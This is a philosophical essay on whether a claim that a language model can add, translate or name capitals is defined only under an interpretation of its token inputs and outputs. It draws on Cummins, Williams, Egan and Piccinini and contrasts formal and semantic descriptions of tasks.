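# Whether capability claims about language models depend on interpreting their inputs and outputs

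## From tokens to a claim about what a model can do

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and produces a continuation of it. If someone types "What is 23 + 34?" and the program returns "57", most people would say that it can add. Similar claims are common in writing about artificial intelligence, such as that a model can translate, pass a bar exam or name the capital of Poland. Philosophers tend to call what a model can do an ability or a capacity, and people who test models call it a capability.

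It is less clear what the exchange about 23 and 34 has shown. One right answer is weak evidence for anything, since luck or a memorised sum could also produce it. Even a thousand right answers would leave another difficulty. Addition is an operation on numbers, but the program received a string of sixteen characters and returned two more, and the trained part of it does not operate even on characters. Somebody has read "23", "34" and "57" as numerals in order to claim that the program can add. Evaluators seldom ask whether the claim depends on that reading. *Position* (2025), a conference paper on the testing of AI systems, criticises evaluations for treating scores as measurements of capability without defining "capability".

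### What happens between the question and the answer

The tokenizer, a small separate program, first cuts the text into chunks from a fixed list and replaces each chunk with an integer. The chunks are called *tokens*, and the list is the model's vocabulary. *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, OpenAI's guide to its tokenizers, uses the string "2 + 2 = 4" as an example. The tokenizer for GPT-4 converts it into seven integers: 17, 489, 220, 17, 284, 220, 19. The numeral "2" is 17, "4" is 19, and a space is 220. These integers only mark positions in the list, so adding the two labels for "2" does not give the label for "4". The tokenizer for the older GPT-3 models needs only five integers for the same string. It labels the first "2" 17 and the second 362, because the second token includes the space before the numeral.

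Tokenizers also don't have to split numbers where the decimal system would. Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that GPT-3 processes "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". Other developers have chosen more regular schemes. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's latest open models and the newer versions of Meta's Llama have a token for every number of up to three digits, while the Qwen models use one token per digit. Of the 19 commonly tested model families that *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) classifies, nine have multi-digit tokens and ten have only single-digit tokens. So the answer "57" is one token for some models and two for others.

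The list of integers then goes into a function that Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, write as p_θ. Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The function maps a finite list of tokens to a vector z, which holds one real number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are raw scores called logits, and a higher logit means a likelier next token. *Token function* is a plainer name for this mapping.

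Raw scores can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a further step turns them into probabilities. The usual formula is the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the *temperature*. For example, if a vocabulary has only three tokens, "57", "56" and "Fifty", with made-up scores of 6, 3 and 2, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. At T = 2 they are about 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The order stays the same, but a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly.

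*Agentic AI* (2024) points out that a language model alone specifies a distribution over the next token and leaves open how to produce an output from it. A sampling procedure must choose the token. Greedy sampling always takes the most probable token, so it always returns "57" in the toy case. Random sampling at T = 1 returns it about 94 times in 100. The program appends the chosen token to the list, runs the token function again on the longer list, and repeats until a stopping rule applies. A model with single-digit tokens therefore needs one run for "5" and another for "7".

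Last, a decoder turns the chosen integers back into characters. This step can merge things that the token function keeps apart. If a vocabulary contains "5", "7" and "57", then two different token lists spell the same answer. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, draw the consequence for probabilities. The probability of a character string s is the sum over every token list t that decodes to it:

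P(s) = Σ P(t), over all t with decode(t) = s

Text therefore enters only through the encoder and leaves only through the decoder. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (2024) defines a tokenizer as this pair of maps, one from character strings to token sequences and one back. The definition places no further condition on either map and does not involve anything the text might refer to, such as numbers or cities.

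The token function operates on integer labels, not text. An engineer could renumber the whole vocabulary and reorder the model's input and output tables to match, and users would notice no difference. The tokenizer determines which characters an integer represents. In OpenAI's example, an equals sign with a space before it is 796 for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4 and 314 for GPT-4o. The function does a great deal of arithmetic on labels, weights and scores, but its inputs do not include the numbers the question is about, such as 23. Whether some internal state comes to represent 23 is an empirical matter that the inputs and outputs alone do not settle.

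### From a claim to a test

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin offer a vocabulary for turning a capability claim into something testable. The claim has the form "M is able to X", where M names a model and X a capability. Testers must first decide what would count as doing X, and this decision is the *operationalisation*. It yields *queries*, which are the problems on which the capability could show itself, and a *success condition* for each query, which is the rule for what counts as getting it right. Their running example is Kevin, a man who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Each vase is a query, and Kevin succeeds if his verdict agrees with what the testers already know about the vase. For the capability to add positive two-digit integers, a query is a pair such as (23, 34), and success is an output that matches their sum.

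A language model can't take a pair of numbers directly, so a *prompting strategy* has to turn the query into an input. The simplest strategy is a template that maps (x, y) to "What is x + y?", so (23, 34) becomes "What is 23 + 34?". Other templates would map the same pair to "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" or "twenty-three plus thirty-four". These strings become different token lists, but the problem is the same in each.

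The difference matters in practice because models respond to the input. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) tested models on arithmetic expressions written in plain digits and in six other number formats. The researchers accepted answers to the formatted versions in any format. For some models, accuracy on one of the six formats matched or exceeded accuracy on plain digits. Accuracy on the other five was generally lower, although most models still coped fairly well, with Gemini 2.5 Pro a marked exception. A description of this drop should make clear that the numbers were written differently but the arithmetic was no harder. The researchers could accept answers in any format only because they defined success as giving the correct number, however it was written.

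Much smaller changes can have much larger effects. Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the opening "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The most likely continuation was the rest of the proverb, and the token for "one", with its leading space, had a probability of 0.98. When they added a single space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the model's continuation was about the ills of the world. An English reader would see the same unfinished proverb in both prompts, but the added space gives the token function a longer list with an ending that was rare in the training text.

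Prompt wording is one of what Harding and Sharadin call *background conditions*, the circumstances of a test that are not part of the capability. For Kevin, these include the lighting in the room and the time he has with each vase. For a language model, they include the prompting strategy, the sampling procedure, and anything a developer adds that the user can't see, such as hidden instructions or a content filter. Even in an ordinary chat with GPT-4, OpenAI estimates that three extra tokens are added to each message and three more to open the reply.

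More surprisingly, Harding and Sharadin also put the tokenizer on this list, identifying the model with the token function alone. An engineer may object, since training ties the function to one tokenizer. They reply that evaluators do vary these surroundings, that a non-standard tokenization has sometimes improved a model's results, and that some evaluations use token probabilities directly without producing text. They concede that the boundary is largely conventional. Their rule of thumb is to count a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed across all evaluations of that model.

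If M is the token function, as under this convention, then everything that makes the exchange a piece of text lies outside M. "M is able to add" then describes a mapping from lists of labels to scores in terms of numbers. Including the tokenizer in M would replace the labels with characters, which are still not numbers.

The vocabulary also distinguishes a failed test from a missing capability. In the toy case above, random sampling gives a wrong or unfinished answer about six times in 100, while greedy sampling on the same token function gives none. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation that still needs a diagnosis, since unstable generation, an ambiguous question or an error in reading off the answer could have caused it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction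 between competence (having the capability) and performance (showing it). It uses Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", which they use in a technical sense.

### Two descriptions of one exchange

An *interpretation* maps strings to what they stand for. The everyday interpretation of numerals maps "57" to the number 57. Decoding is a separate step that produces only the characters "5" and "7". The everyday interpretation also maps "fifty-seven" and "LVII" to 57. The set of all strings that an interpretation maps to the same thing is a *meaning class*.

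The exchange fits more than one interpretation. If the numerals are read in base eight, where the left-hand digit counts eights, then "23" stands for nineteen, "34" for twenty-eight and "57" for forty-seven, and nineteen plus twenty-eight is forty-seven. The program has added correctly on either reading, but it has added different numbers. Nobody would seriously propose base eight for a question in ordinary English, but that is because of a convention that isn't written in the digits.

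A *semantic description* of the task uses an interpretation to identify inputs and outputs by what they mean, such as "given a question about two numbers, produce an expression for their sum." A *formal description* of the same exchange identifies them only by shape or token identity. It might cover one input, such as "given this list of integers, give the highest score to the token that spells '57'," or every input, such as "give the highest score to the token that is statistically most likely to come next."

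These descriptions can disagree about what counts as success. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophy paper, gives the example of a model that has learned to answer "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, hardly anyone hears of it for a while, and nobody retrains the model. "Warsaw" is now wrong if the task is to name the capital, but still right if the task is to predict the most likely next word, because people are still writing it. The two descriptions of addition would disagree in the same way about a particular sum if most of the people who wrote it down had made the same mistake.

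They can also differ on which models are doing the same thing. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that models with multi-digit tokens and models with single-digit tokens learn "fundamentally different arithmetic tasks", since a multi-digit model must produce a whole answer such as "578" in one run of the token function, while a single-digit model produces only the next digit. That seems fair as a formal description, and it may well be the right one for someone studying the models' internal mechanisms. But anyone who ranks the two kinds of model by how well they add is using a semantic description, under which both perform the same task.

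Most large-scale testing relies on automatic scorers. A *scorer* is anything that turns a model's output into a verdict, such as a string comparison, a program or another model. Many scorers compute a *format-level score*, which depends on the identity, position or probability of output tokens and involves no judgement of what the output means. For the exchange about 23 and 34, such a scorer could check whether the output is exactly the string "57". It could instead use the probability of the token "57", which was 0.94 in the toy example. The exact check would give no credit to "fifty-seven", although that reply belongs to the same meaning class.

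Two questions remain. The first is whether a capability such as adding can be specified in terms of strings or tokens alone. The second is whether a score computed without interpreting the strings can support a claim about adding, or only a claim about strings. A negative answer to the first would not settle the second, because a measurement can be good evidence of something without defining it. For example, the height of the mercury in a thermometer is good evidence of a fever, but doctors don't define fever that way.

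## The argument that a capability is defined only under an interpretation

The question of whether strings alone can specify a capability such as adding predates language models. Robert Cummins raised it about an ordinary adding machine in *Interpretational Semantics*, a chapter of his book *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989). Addition takes numbers and returns a number, but numbers are not physical, so it is odd that a physical device can do anything with them. Cummins answered that the device works on numerals, and that it adds because those numerals stand for numbers.

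### The adding machine

A user of a calculator presses clear, the first number, plus, the second number and equals, and the machine shows something on its display. Let g be the function from button presses to displays. The wiring determines g, and an engineer could write g out in full without knowing that any of the marks on the buttons or display were numerals. Cummins says that the machine *satisfies* g. It can't satisfy addition in this sense, since no button press is a number. It *instantiates* addition, which means that it satisfies a function whose inputs and outputs stand for the inputs and outputs of addition.

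Let f be the function on meanings, which here is addition, and let I be the interpretation. The machine instantiates f under I if, for every input x in the relevant range,

I(g(x)) = f(I(x))

On the left, the machine runs and someone then reads the display. For 23 and 34, the display is the string "57", and I("57") is the number 57. On the right, someone reads the buttons and then does the sum. I maps the button presses to the pair (23, 34), and f(23, 34) is also 57. Cummins pictures this as London's Tower Bridge, with addition as the upper span, g as the lower span, and the interpretation as the towers that join them.

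The requirement that the equation hold "for every input" rules out reading the numerals in base eight. That reading makes the equation true for 23 and 34, as the earlier example showed, but not for "27 + 34". An ordinary machine displays "61" for that input. In base eight, the inputs stand for twenty-three and twenty-eight, which add up to fifty-one, but "61" stands for forty-nine. More contrived readings can satisfy the equation for every input, so the choice of I must also be restricted.

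Cummins writes the condition slightly differently, as g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y). The two versions agree for a calculator, because each number has only one display, but they differ when two outputs have the same meaning. "Fifty-seven" also stands for 57, so his version would require a program that prints "57" to print "fifty-seven" as well, which it can't do in the same reply. The equation above requires only that the output stand for the right number, so it suits language models better.

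Sampling calls for another adjustment. Under greedy sampling, a language model's g is a function in the ordinary sense. Under random sampling the output varies, and the natural replacement for the equation is a probability:

P(success on x) = Σ P(y | x), over all y with I(y) = f(I(x))

The sum includes every output in a meaning class. In the earlier toy example, "57" had a probability of 0.94. If the token "Fifty" always led to "Fifty-seven", the probability of a correct answer would be about 0.95. Cummins's account allows for imperfect performance, because he requires only that the right display would "normally" follow and treats the match between g and f as a matter of degree.

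The condition does not depend on the labels on the buttons. If the buttons were mislabelled and the display wires crossed, the owner could still work out what each button and display stood for by looking for a mapping that made the equation true. Cummins concludes that a display has a meaning within the machine, which may differ from its conventional meaning, and that for the machine to represent numbers is just for such a mapping to exist. People who use a chatbot would probably be less willing to say it can add if its digits were scrambled.

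Other philosophers describe addition by machine in much the same way. Frances Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, says that a physical system computes addition if and only if a suitable mapping exists from its physical states to numbers, and she notes the similarity to Cummins. William Ramsey (2007), in *Representation in classical computational theories*, points out that computers convert representations of numbers into representations of sums, rather than literally converting numbers into sums. He adds that this leaves open whether anything between the input and the output represents anything. Someone can therefore claim that a program can add without committing to a view about what goes on inside it.

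### Warsaw and Kraków

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams asks whether a model's internal states can represent things in the world. He thinks the answer depends partly on which tasks the model succeeds at, so he first has to say what its tasks are. This is difficult because a language model, unlike a calculator, has no single obvious task.

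People describe language models as summarising, translating and answering factual questions. These descriptions treat the text as meaningful, and some also depend on facts about the world. "Paris" is a good answer to "What is the capital of France?" because of what the question and answer mean and which city is France's capital. But Williams points out that every such capacity also has a rival formal description, as next-token prediction. Under that description, the model succeeds if it matches the patterns of human writing, whatever that writing is about.

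In his example, Poland's capital has moved to Kraków, but the model and most people still answer "Warsaw". This shows the difference between the two. One can extend the example to a later date, when people have learned of the move and "Kraków" has become the usual way to finish the sentence.

| Description of the task | Before the move | Just after the move | Once people write "Kraków" |
|---|---|---|---|
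| Name the capital of Poland | "Warsaw" succeeds | "Warsaw" fails | "Warsaw" fails |
| Predict the most likely next word | "Warsaw" succeeds | "Warsaw" succeeds | "Warsaw" fails |

The model and its answer are the same in all three columns, and an observer could not determine from the model's parameters or output which row to use. The table also shows that the formal description depends on facts outside the model. Whether "Warsaw" is the most likely next word depends on what people write, which is as much outside the model as the Polish constitution is.

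The two descriptions can conflict even without imagining that a capital has changed. If a prompt suggests a writer who is bad at geography, the most likely continuation may well be false. Williams gives this example, and he also expects "Australia" to occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". How often words occur together is only a rough guide to the most likely end of a particular sentence, so these pairs only suggest where the two descriptions might conflict.

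The choice also affects how researchers should score experiments. Chen and colleagues altered the internal activity of two language models so that it matched a city's true location less well, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. They counted an answer as correct if it was geographically true. Williams objects that both models were trained only to predict text. He defines a model's task by its training history, so he would have measured how probable each answer was instead.

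### The argument in steps

Neither philosopher argues in so many words that a capability is defined only under an interpretation. Cummins is explaining computation and Williams is asking about representation. But their points combine into an argument for that conclusion:

1. To say that M is able to X is to say that M would reliably succeed at X, so the claim is indefinite until someone fixes what counts as success.
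2. M's behaviour is a mapping from strings to strings, and such a mapping fits both semantic and formal descriptions.
3. These descriptions can give opposite verdicts on the same output.
4. The success condition that belongs to X treats the strings as standing for something.
5. So the claim that M is able to X is definite only under an interpretation.

According to the *strong thesis*, premise 4 covers all capabilities, so every capability needs a semantic description. According to the *weak thesis*, it covers only those for which success depends on what a text means or on facts about the world.

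Premise 1 follows from Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability. Some technical definitions that seem to leave out success still depend on it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of test items with similar features. This definition does not mention meaning, but performance is how well or badly a model does on the items, so somebody has already decided what doing well is.

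*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring capabilities between models, is more explicit about where that decision goes. It ties each capability to a metric m, which scores the model's behaviour on a query q posed with a prompt p. The capability is present if the average score clears a baseline τ:

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

The average is over a distribution of queries and a distribution of prompts, and the definition requires the result to be robust to "minor semantic perturbations" of both. Somebody has to read two prompts to know whether the difference between them is minor in meaning. So the definition uses meaning to group inputs, even for a capability whose metric only compares strings.

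Premise 2 is true, but it proves little by itself. Cummins gives the example of a recipe for turning eggs into hollandaise sauce. We could treat the eggs as symbols, but nobody does, and a cook can make hollandaise without interpreting the ingredients. Ramsey has a more general complaint about descriptions that appeal to content. It is easy to invent new ways of classifying a computer's states, and each allows some generalisations that the others miss, so anyone who favours classifying them by meaning has to show that doing so provides something worth having. He is writing about symbols inside a computational system, but the same demand is reasonable for a model's inputs and outputs.

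The Warsaw example supports premise 3, but it compares the semantic description with only one formal alternative. Another alternative, the rule "output 'Warsaw' until the date of the move and 'Kraków' from then on", mentions only strings and a date, yet it agrees with "name the capital" on every occasion. Column addition is a less contrived example from arithmetic. It is a set of rules for writing one digit under another and carrying a 1, and a person could follow it without knowing that digits stand for anything. Given "23" and "34" it produces "57", and it always agrees with addition on ordinary decimal numerals. So premise 3 can't be strengthened to say that every formal description goes wrong somewhere.

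These rivals still depend on the semantic description in another way. The rule about Warsaw is right only because whoever wrote it found out when the capital moved. Column addition covers decimal digits, so "twenty-three plus thirty-four" and "XXIII + XXXIV" each need further rules. All of these rules belong to one capability because the strings they produce stand for the same sums. Replacing each number with the set of all numerals that stand for it makes the sets look arbitrary unless one mentions the number, since each set contains Arabic and Roman numerals that have no shape in common. A reader raised this objection in an online discussion of the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's paper *Computation without Representation*. A formal description can match a semantic one case by case, but it does not explain why those cases belong to one capability.

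One objection to this conclusion is that the token function operates on integer labels, so it may seem unable to have a capability that depends on numbers or on Poland. Egan discusses a similar puzzle about minds in *In defense of narrow mindedness*. It concerns a view, which she traces to Jerry Fodor, that computational processes are sensitive only to the non-semantic properties of the symbols they work on. Christopher Peacocke had argued that this view involves a contradiction. Egan replies that psychologists can specify what they want to explain by its relation to the world, yet classify the internal states that explain it without mentioning the world. Similarly, a locksmith can describe a key completely by its shape, but whether it can open a certain front door also depends on the lock. If the owner changes the lock, the key loses that ability without changing, much as the model in the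 Warsaw example stops giving the right capital.

### Three kinds of task

Premise 4 has to be tested on particular tasks, because the success conditions of different tasks are about different things.

**Questions about the world.** Here the argument goes through. The success condition needs an interpretation and also a state of the world, w:

I(g(x)) = f_w(I(x))

If x is a question about the capital of Poland, f_w returns Warsaw in one state of the world and Kraków in another. Someone could know exactly what "Warsaw" means and still be unable to tell whether the answer is correct. An interpretation alone therefore does not define this capability, and the argument's conclusion is incomplete.

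Addition needs no w, since 23 and 34 make 57 however the world changes. It is therefore a harder case for the argument than geography, because the procedure for column addition never needs updating. A formal description is enough if an evaluator claims only that a program turns pairs of decimal numerals into the numeral that column addition produces. But most people who say that a program can add mean more than this. They would also expect it to handle "twenty-three plus thirty-four", and they would accept "fifty-seven" as a correct answer.

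**Preserving content.** A translation has to say what the original says. For a translation from English into French, this gives a version of the condition with two interpretations and no change of meaning between them:

I_French(g(x)) = I_English(x)

A translation's success can depend on the text's meaning without depending on its truth. If the English text claims that Kraków is the capital of Poland, a good French version makes the same false claim, and a translator who quietly corrected it would have made an error. The output also has to be in French, so a program that returned the English text unchanged would fail even though it preserved the meaning.

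Translation can also be given a competing formal definition, which is to produce the text that people would most probably have written. Text that meets this definition can still be a wrong translation where a mistranslation is common. For example, the French "actuellement" means "currently" but looks like the English "actually". If most writers who translated a certain phrase into English wrote "actually", that would be the most likely output and still a wrong translation.

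Summaries are a harder case. A summary must not contradict the document and must keep what is important, so its success condition involves meaning. This holds even for a summary made only of sentences copied from the document. A string comparison can confirm that the sentences are there, but choosing the right ones requires a judgement about what they mean. But a document has many acceptable summaries, and nobody has a function f that takes the content of a document to the content of the correct summary. Cummins foresaw a difficulty of this sort, which he called the specification problem. His account of the adding machine works because mathematicians defined addition independently of any machine. There may be no such independent definition for something like recognising faces, and he feared that theorists would then have to fall back on pointing at what humans do. The argument therefore shows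 that a success condition for summaries needs an interpretation, but it does not supply that condition.

Premise 4 is false for purely formal tasks, such as copying a string. If the input is "57", the output "57" is right and "fifty-seven" is wrong, even though both stand for the same number. An evaluator who marked by meaning would accept a failed copy. The success condition is g(x) = x, which applies equally to a meaningless string such as "qzx##7".

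Closing brackets works in the same way. After "([{" the right continuation is "}])", and the rule needs only a list of matching pairs and an instruction to close the most recently opened bracket first. JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, has a published grammar that defines which strings are valid. A file that lists Kraków as the capital of Poland is valid JSON if the braces, quotation marks and commas are in order, and correcting the capital to Warsaw doesn't affect its validity. Predicting the next token is also a formal task by Williams's description, and developers train most language models on it first, so the strong thesis should cover it.

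A defender of the strong thesis could reply that copying does have an interpretation, under which every string stands for itself. Then I(x) = x, and the condition I(g(x)) = f(I(x)) becomes g(x) = f(x). But this is what Cummins means by satisfying a function. In his example, a set mousetrap satisfies a function from being tripped to snapping shut, and nobody has to interpret the mousetrap for it to do so. If letting everything stand for itself counts as an interpretation, the strong thesis is true of everything, and we learn nothing from it about language models in particular.

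One could also defend the argument by pointing to decoding. The token function outputs integers, so even checking that the model has copied "57" requires a mapping from integers to characters. A capability to copy characters is therefore not a capability of the token function alone. But decoding only produces characters and doesn't interpret what they might stand for. A tester could also define copying over token lists, without the decoder, although that would be a slightly different task because different token lists can spell the same text.

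The instruction is a more serious matter, because a user who wants a copy usually types something like "Repeat the following text exactly", and a model that responds properly to many wordings of that request is doing something that depends on meaning. But the instruction is part of how the tester poses the task. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the prompting strategy is a background condition, and the query is the string to be copied. A tester could give no instruction in English and instead show the model several strings, each followed by its copy, and then a new string. The claim that the model can follow instructions to copy is semantic, however, because its success condition also covers the instruction.

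Many real tasks mix formal and semantic success conditions. "Give the capital of Poland in valid JSON" has a formal part and a factual part, and an output can meet one condition and fail the other. The question "How many times does the letter r occur in 'strawberry'?" has a semantic success condition even though it is only about a string, because "3" and "three" are both right in virtue of the number they stand for.

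### Is the weak thesis trivial?

The strong thesis fails on formal tasks. The objection to the weak thesis is that it seems too obvious to need an argument. If success at a capability depends on meaning, a description of that capability has to mention meaning. Ramsey finds this kind of circularity in a debate about the symbols inside computational systems. Some philosophers held that theorists must treat those symbols as meaningful to explain how the systems can be rational. Ramsey replied that if "rational" just means being driven by meaningful states such as beliefs, the argument assumes its conclusion.

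The weak thesis can avoid the circle if we can pick out the relevant capabilities without first deciding how to describe them. The Warsaw example suggests we could do this by holding the input and output strings fixed while varying either the facts or what the strings mean. If the right verdict changes, it doesn't depend on the strings alone, so no rule that uses only the strings can be the success condition. We could add a date to the rule, as with the list that switches to "Kraków", but we would have to consult the facts again to choose the date.

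By this test, copying does not depend on what symbols mean. If people began using "57" for some other number, a copy of "57" would still be a copy. Likewise, a valid JSON file would still be valid, and closed brackets would still be closed. Translation does depend on meaning, because a correct translation could become wrong if a French word changed its meaning.

The test also shows that column addition defines the right answers only under an interpretation, even though its rules don't appear to mention numbers. For the input "27 + 34", the output "61" is correct if the numerals are decimal and incorrect if they are in base eight, although the strings are the same. Someone who uses the decimal rules for carrying has already decided which numbers the digits stand for.

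## Accounts that describe capabilities without meaning

A sceptic can accept that "61" is right in decimal and wrong in base eight, and still deny that the machine adds. On this view, a rule for strings fully describes what the machine does, and its output is about numbers or capitals only when someone reads it that way.

### Prediction as the only task

On the simplest version of this view, a language model has one task, predicting the next token, and any other task is the observer's description. Iwan Williams gives a good argument for this in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* He uses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's idea that what counts as success for an animal depends on what kept its behaviour going in the past. Frogs snap at small black flying things, and the habit has lasted because those things have usually been flies,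 so a frog that swallows some other black speck has failed. During *pre-training*, the first stage of a language model's training, the model guesses the next token in a piece of human text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters according to the token that actually followed. The algorithm does this even when the text is false, so by Shea's test the model's task is prediction.

This explains behaviour that would be odd in a program built to answer questions, such as GPT-2's trouble with an extra space after the start of a proverb. Developers can also measure prediction exactly, without reading anything. The usual measure is the average loss over a text of N tokens:

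L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1})

A lower loss means that the model gave higher probabilities to the tokens that came next.

But two models can have the same loss and differ greatly at arithmetic. Suppose a text has a million tokens, and 100 of them each complete a sum. Model A gives each of those 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, and model B gives each 0.1. This adds only about 0.0002 to B's average loss, which B can offset by giving every other token a probability about 1.0002 times as high as A does. The two models then have the same average loss, but under random sampling A would get about 90 of the sums right and B about 10.

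The sceptic can reply that we should compute the loss only on the tokens that answer sums. We can do that without interpretation once those tokens are grouped, but we have to interpret the text to group them. For example, the "57" after "23 + 34 =" belongs in the group, and so does "fifty-seven" at the end of a story about two flocks of sheep, but the "57" on the front of a bus does not.

Later training makes the view harder to state. Williams describes how OpenAI has people compare pairs of responses, trains a second network to imitate their preferences, and uses that network's ratings to adjust the language model. The raters judge what the responses mean. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues note in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with rewards for correct answers in the required format. After training like this, it is no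 longer clear whose next token the model is supposed to predict. A model judged against ordinary human writing could get worse at prediction, supposedly its only task, while becoming a better assistant, and a model judged against its own probabilities could never fail.

A model can also have capabilities that its training didn't reward, just as some people play chess well even though evolution didn't select for it. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed, regardless of how it came to do so. A model can therefore be predicting tokens and adding at the same time.

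### What a computation is

Philosophers of computation have a more careful version of the sceptic's view. Frances Egan separates the theory of how a system works, which specifies a mathematical function, from its *gloss*, an informal description of what the system's states are about. Her example in *How to think about mental content* comes from David Marr's theory of vision, where an early stage takes the light intensities in an image and calculates how quickly they change from point to point. The gloss is that this stage helps to find edges. Marr's theory describes the stage as a mathematical filter, and the mechanism would compute the same filter even in a world where light behaved very differently.

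The same mathematical function can also serve different purposes. In a theory of reaching that Egan discusses, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. A sailor can use the same subtraction to find the course to a buried treasure, given the positions of the ship and the treasure relative to the home port.

Williams reports an experiment that shows how this might work for a language model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that, in certain layers, models went from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular list of numbers to their internal state. When the researchers added that list to the state for "China", the model tended towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the addition is at best part of the mechanism. On Egan's approach, the addition would belong to the theory, and the statement that the model finds a country's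 capital would be a gloss.

Egan's account still involves interpretation. For a program that adds, the theory already includes the numbers in her mapping, which she calls *mathematical contents*. Facchin objects in *Troubles with mathematical contents* that these contents fail widely accepted requirements on any theory of content.

Egan's view of everyday content also lets scientists describe a capacity by what it is about and explain it in other terms, as she says in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* and her reply to Peacocke. A reader objected in the blog's comments that interpretation must then come first, and so can't be an optional gloss. Egan agreed that interpretation was the starting point, but not that it was part of the explanation. A capability claim belongs with the starting point, since "It can name capitals" identifies something to explain, and the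 addition inside the model is part of an explanation. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan says she keeps interpretation separate from explanation because theorists want a theory to hold even where a particular gloss would not apply.

Gualtiero Piccinini leaves out the numbers too. In *Computation without Representation*, he argues that functional properties, which a mechanistic explanation specifies, identify a computation. People may interpret the computation, but their interpretation doesn't help identify it. He doesn't think a bare mapping can identify it either. In *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015), he warns that a computational description can map onto almost any physical system, so if a mapping were enough, everything would count as a computer. Miłkowski writes in *The False Dichotomy Between Causal Realization and Semantic Computation* that philosophers of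 this school allow for computers whose symbols stand for nothing.

Mark Sprevak has criticised such accounts. He calls the opposing position, that computation requires representation, the received view. In *Rejecting the Received View*, Dewhurst defends Piccinini against Sprevak. Dewhurst argues that if representation is part of computation, then what a system computes depends on an observer, so anyone who wants an objective account should drop representation. In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, Maley agrees that an account without representation would be useful, because representation is so hard to explain, but thinks Piccinini's attempt fails.

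The best-known difficulty for Piccinini, which Shagrir credits to Ned Block and Sprevak in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, involves an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. Each is at either a high or a low voltage, and the output is low only when both inputs are low.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading high as "true" | Reading low as "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | true OR true = true | false AND false = false |
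| high | low | high | true OR false = true | false AND true = false |
| low | high | high | false OR true = true | true AND false = false |
| low | low | low | false OR false = false | true AND true = true |

The gate computes OR on one reading and AND on the other, and nothing inside it determines which reading is correct. Shagrir imagines the gate connected to a robot arm with pressure sensors on two sides. If high voltages stand for pressure, the output shows whether there is pressure on at least one side, and OR explains what the arm does. If low voltages stand for pressure, the output shows whether there is pressure on both sides, and AND explains what the arm does. Shagrir concludes that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes.

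Piccinini and others reply that the gate's causal connections to its immediate surroundings can determine which function it computes, without appealing to meaning. Shagrir answers that the whole system, including those surroundings, can be ambiguous in the same way. Some of Piccinini's allies have responded by appealing to the wider environment, but the dispute is still open.

Piccinini can describe the gate completely by saying that its output is low when both inputs are low and high otherwise. But if someone tests the gate for OR with one high and one low input, the high output passes if high means true and fails if low means true. Piccinini could accept this without giving up his view of computation, because he is explaining what makes a process the computation it is, not what a test of OR should count as correct.

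### Lists of accepted answers

An evaluator could also set mechanisms aside and work from an answer key. For each input string x, let A(x) be a set of accepted output strings. The model has the capability if it reliably meets the condition

g(x) ∈ A(x)

The set of accepted outputs for "What is 23 + 34?" might contain "57", "fifty-seven" and "The answer is 57." Checking an output only requires comparing it with the strings in the set.

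*Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (Wang, 2026) uses string-based tasks of this kind as the basis for its theory of the cost of using AI systems. A task has a set of input strings X, a set of output strings Y, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a score function S that gives each pair of strings a number from 0 to 1. Wang treats two strings as different if any character differs, even if they mean the same thing.

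The proposal is hard to refute by example. Given an interpretation and the facts, every semantic capability corresponds to some set of acceptable strings for each question, even if nobody could write them all down. The sceptic can say that people may use meaning to draw up the list, but that the finished list no longer depends on it.

The list is hard to apply to anything new. A key with one question for each ordered pair of two-digit numbers has 8,100 entries. "What do 23 and 34 come to?" is not among them, and the list doesn't determine whether it should share an entry with "What is 23 + 34?" or whether to accept "57, I think". In Wang's theory, even changing the distribution of inputs makes a formally distinct task. That makes sense for working out costs, but an evaluator who rewords a question usually means to test the same capability. Questions about three-digit numbers raise the same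 problem. If Poland moved its capital, the old key would still define the old capability, even though its answer would be out of date.

Under the proposal, the answer key also cannot be wrong. If a typist enters "56" as the only accepted answer to 23 + 34, a model that answers "57" by definition lacks the capability on that question. In practice, anyone who noticed the entry would correct it to match the sum of the two numbers.

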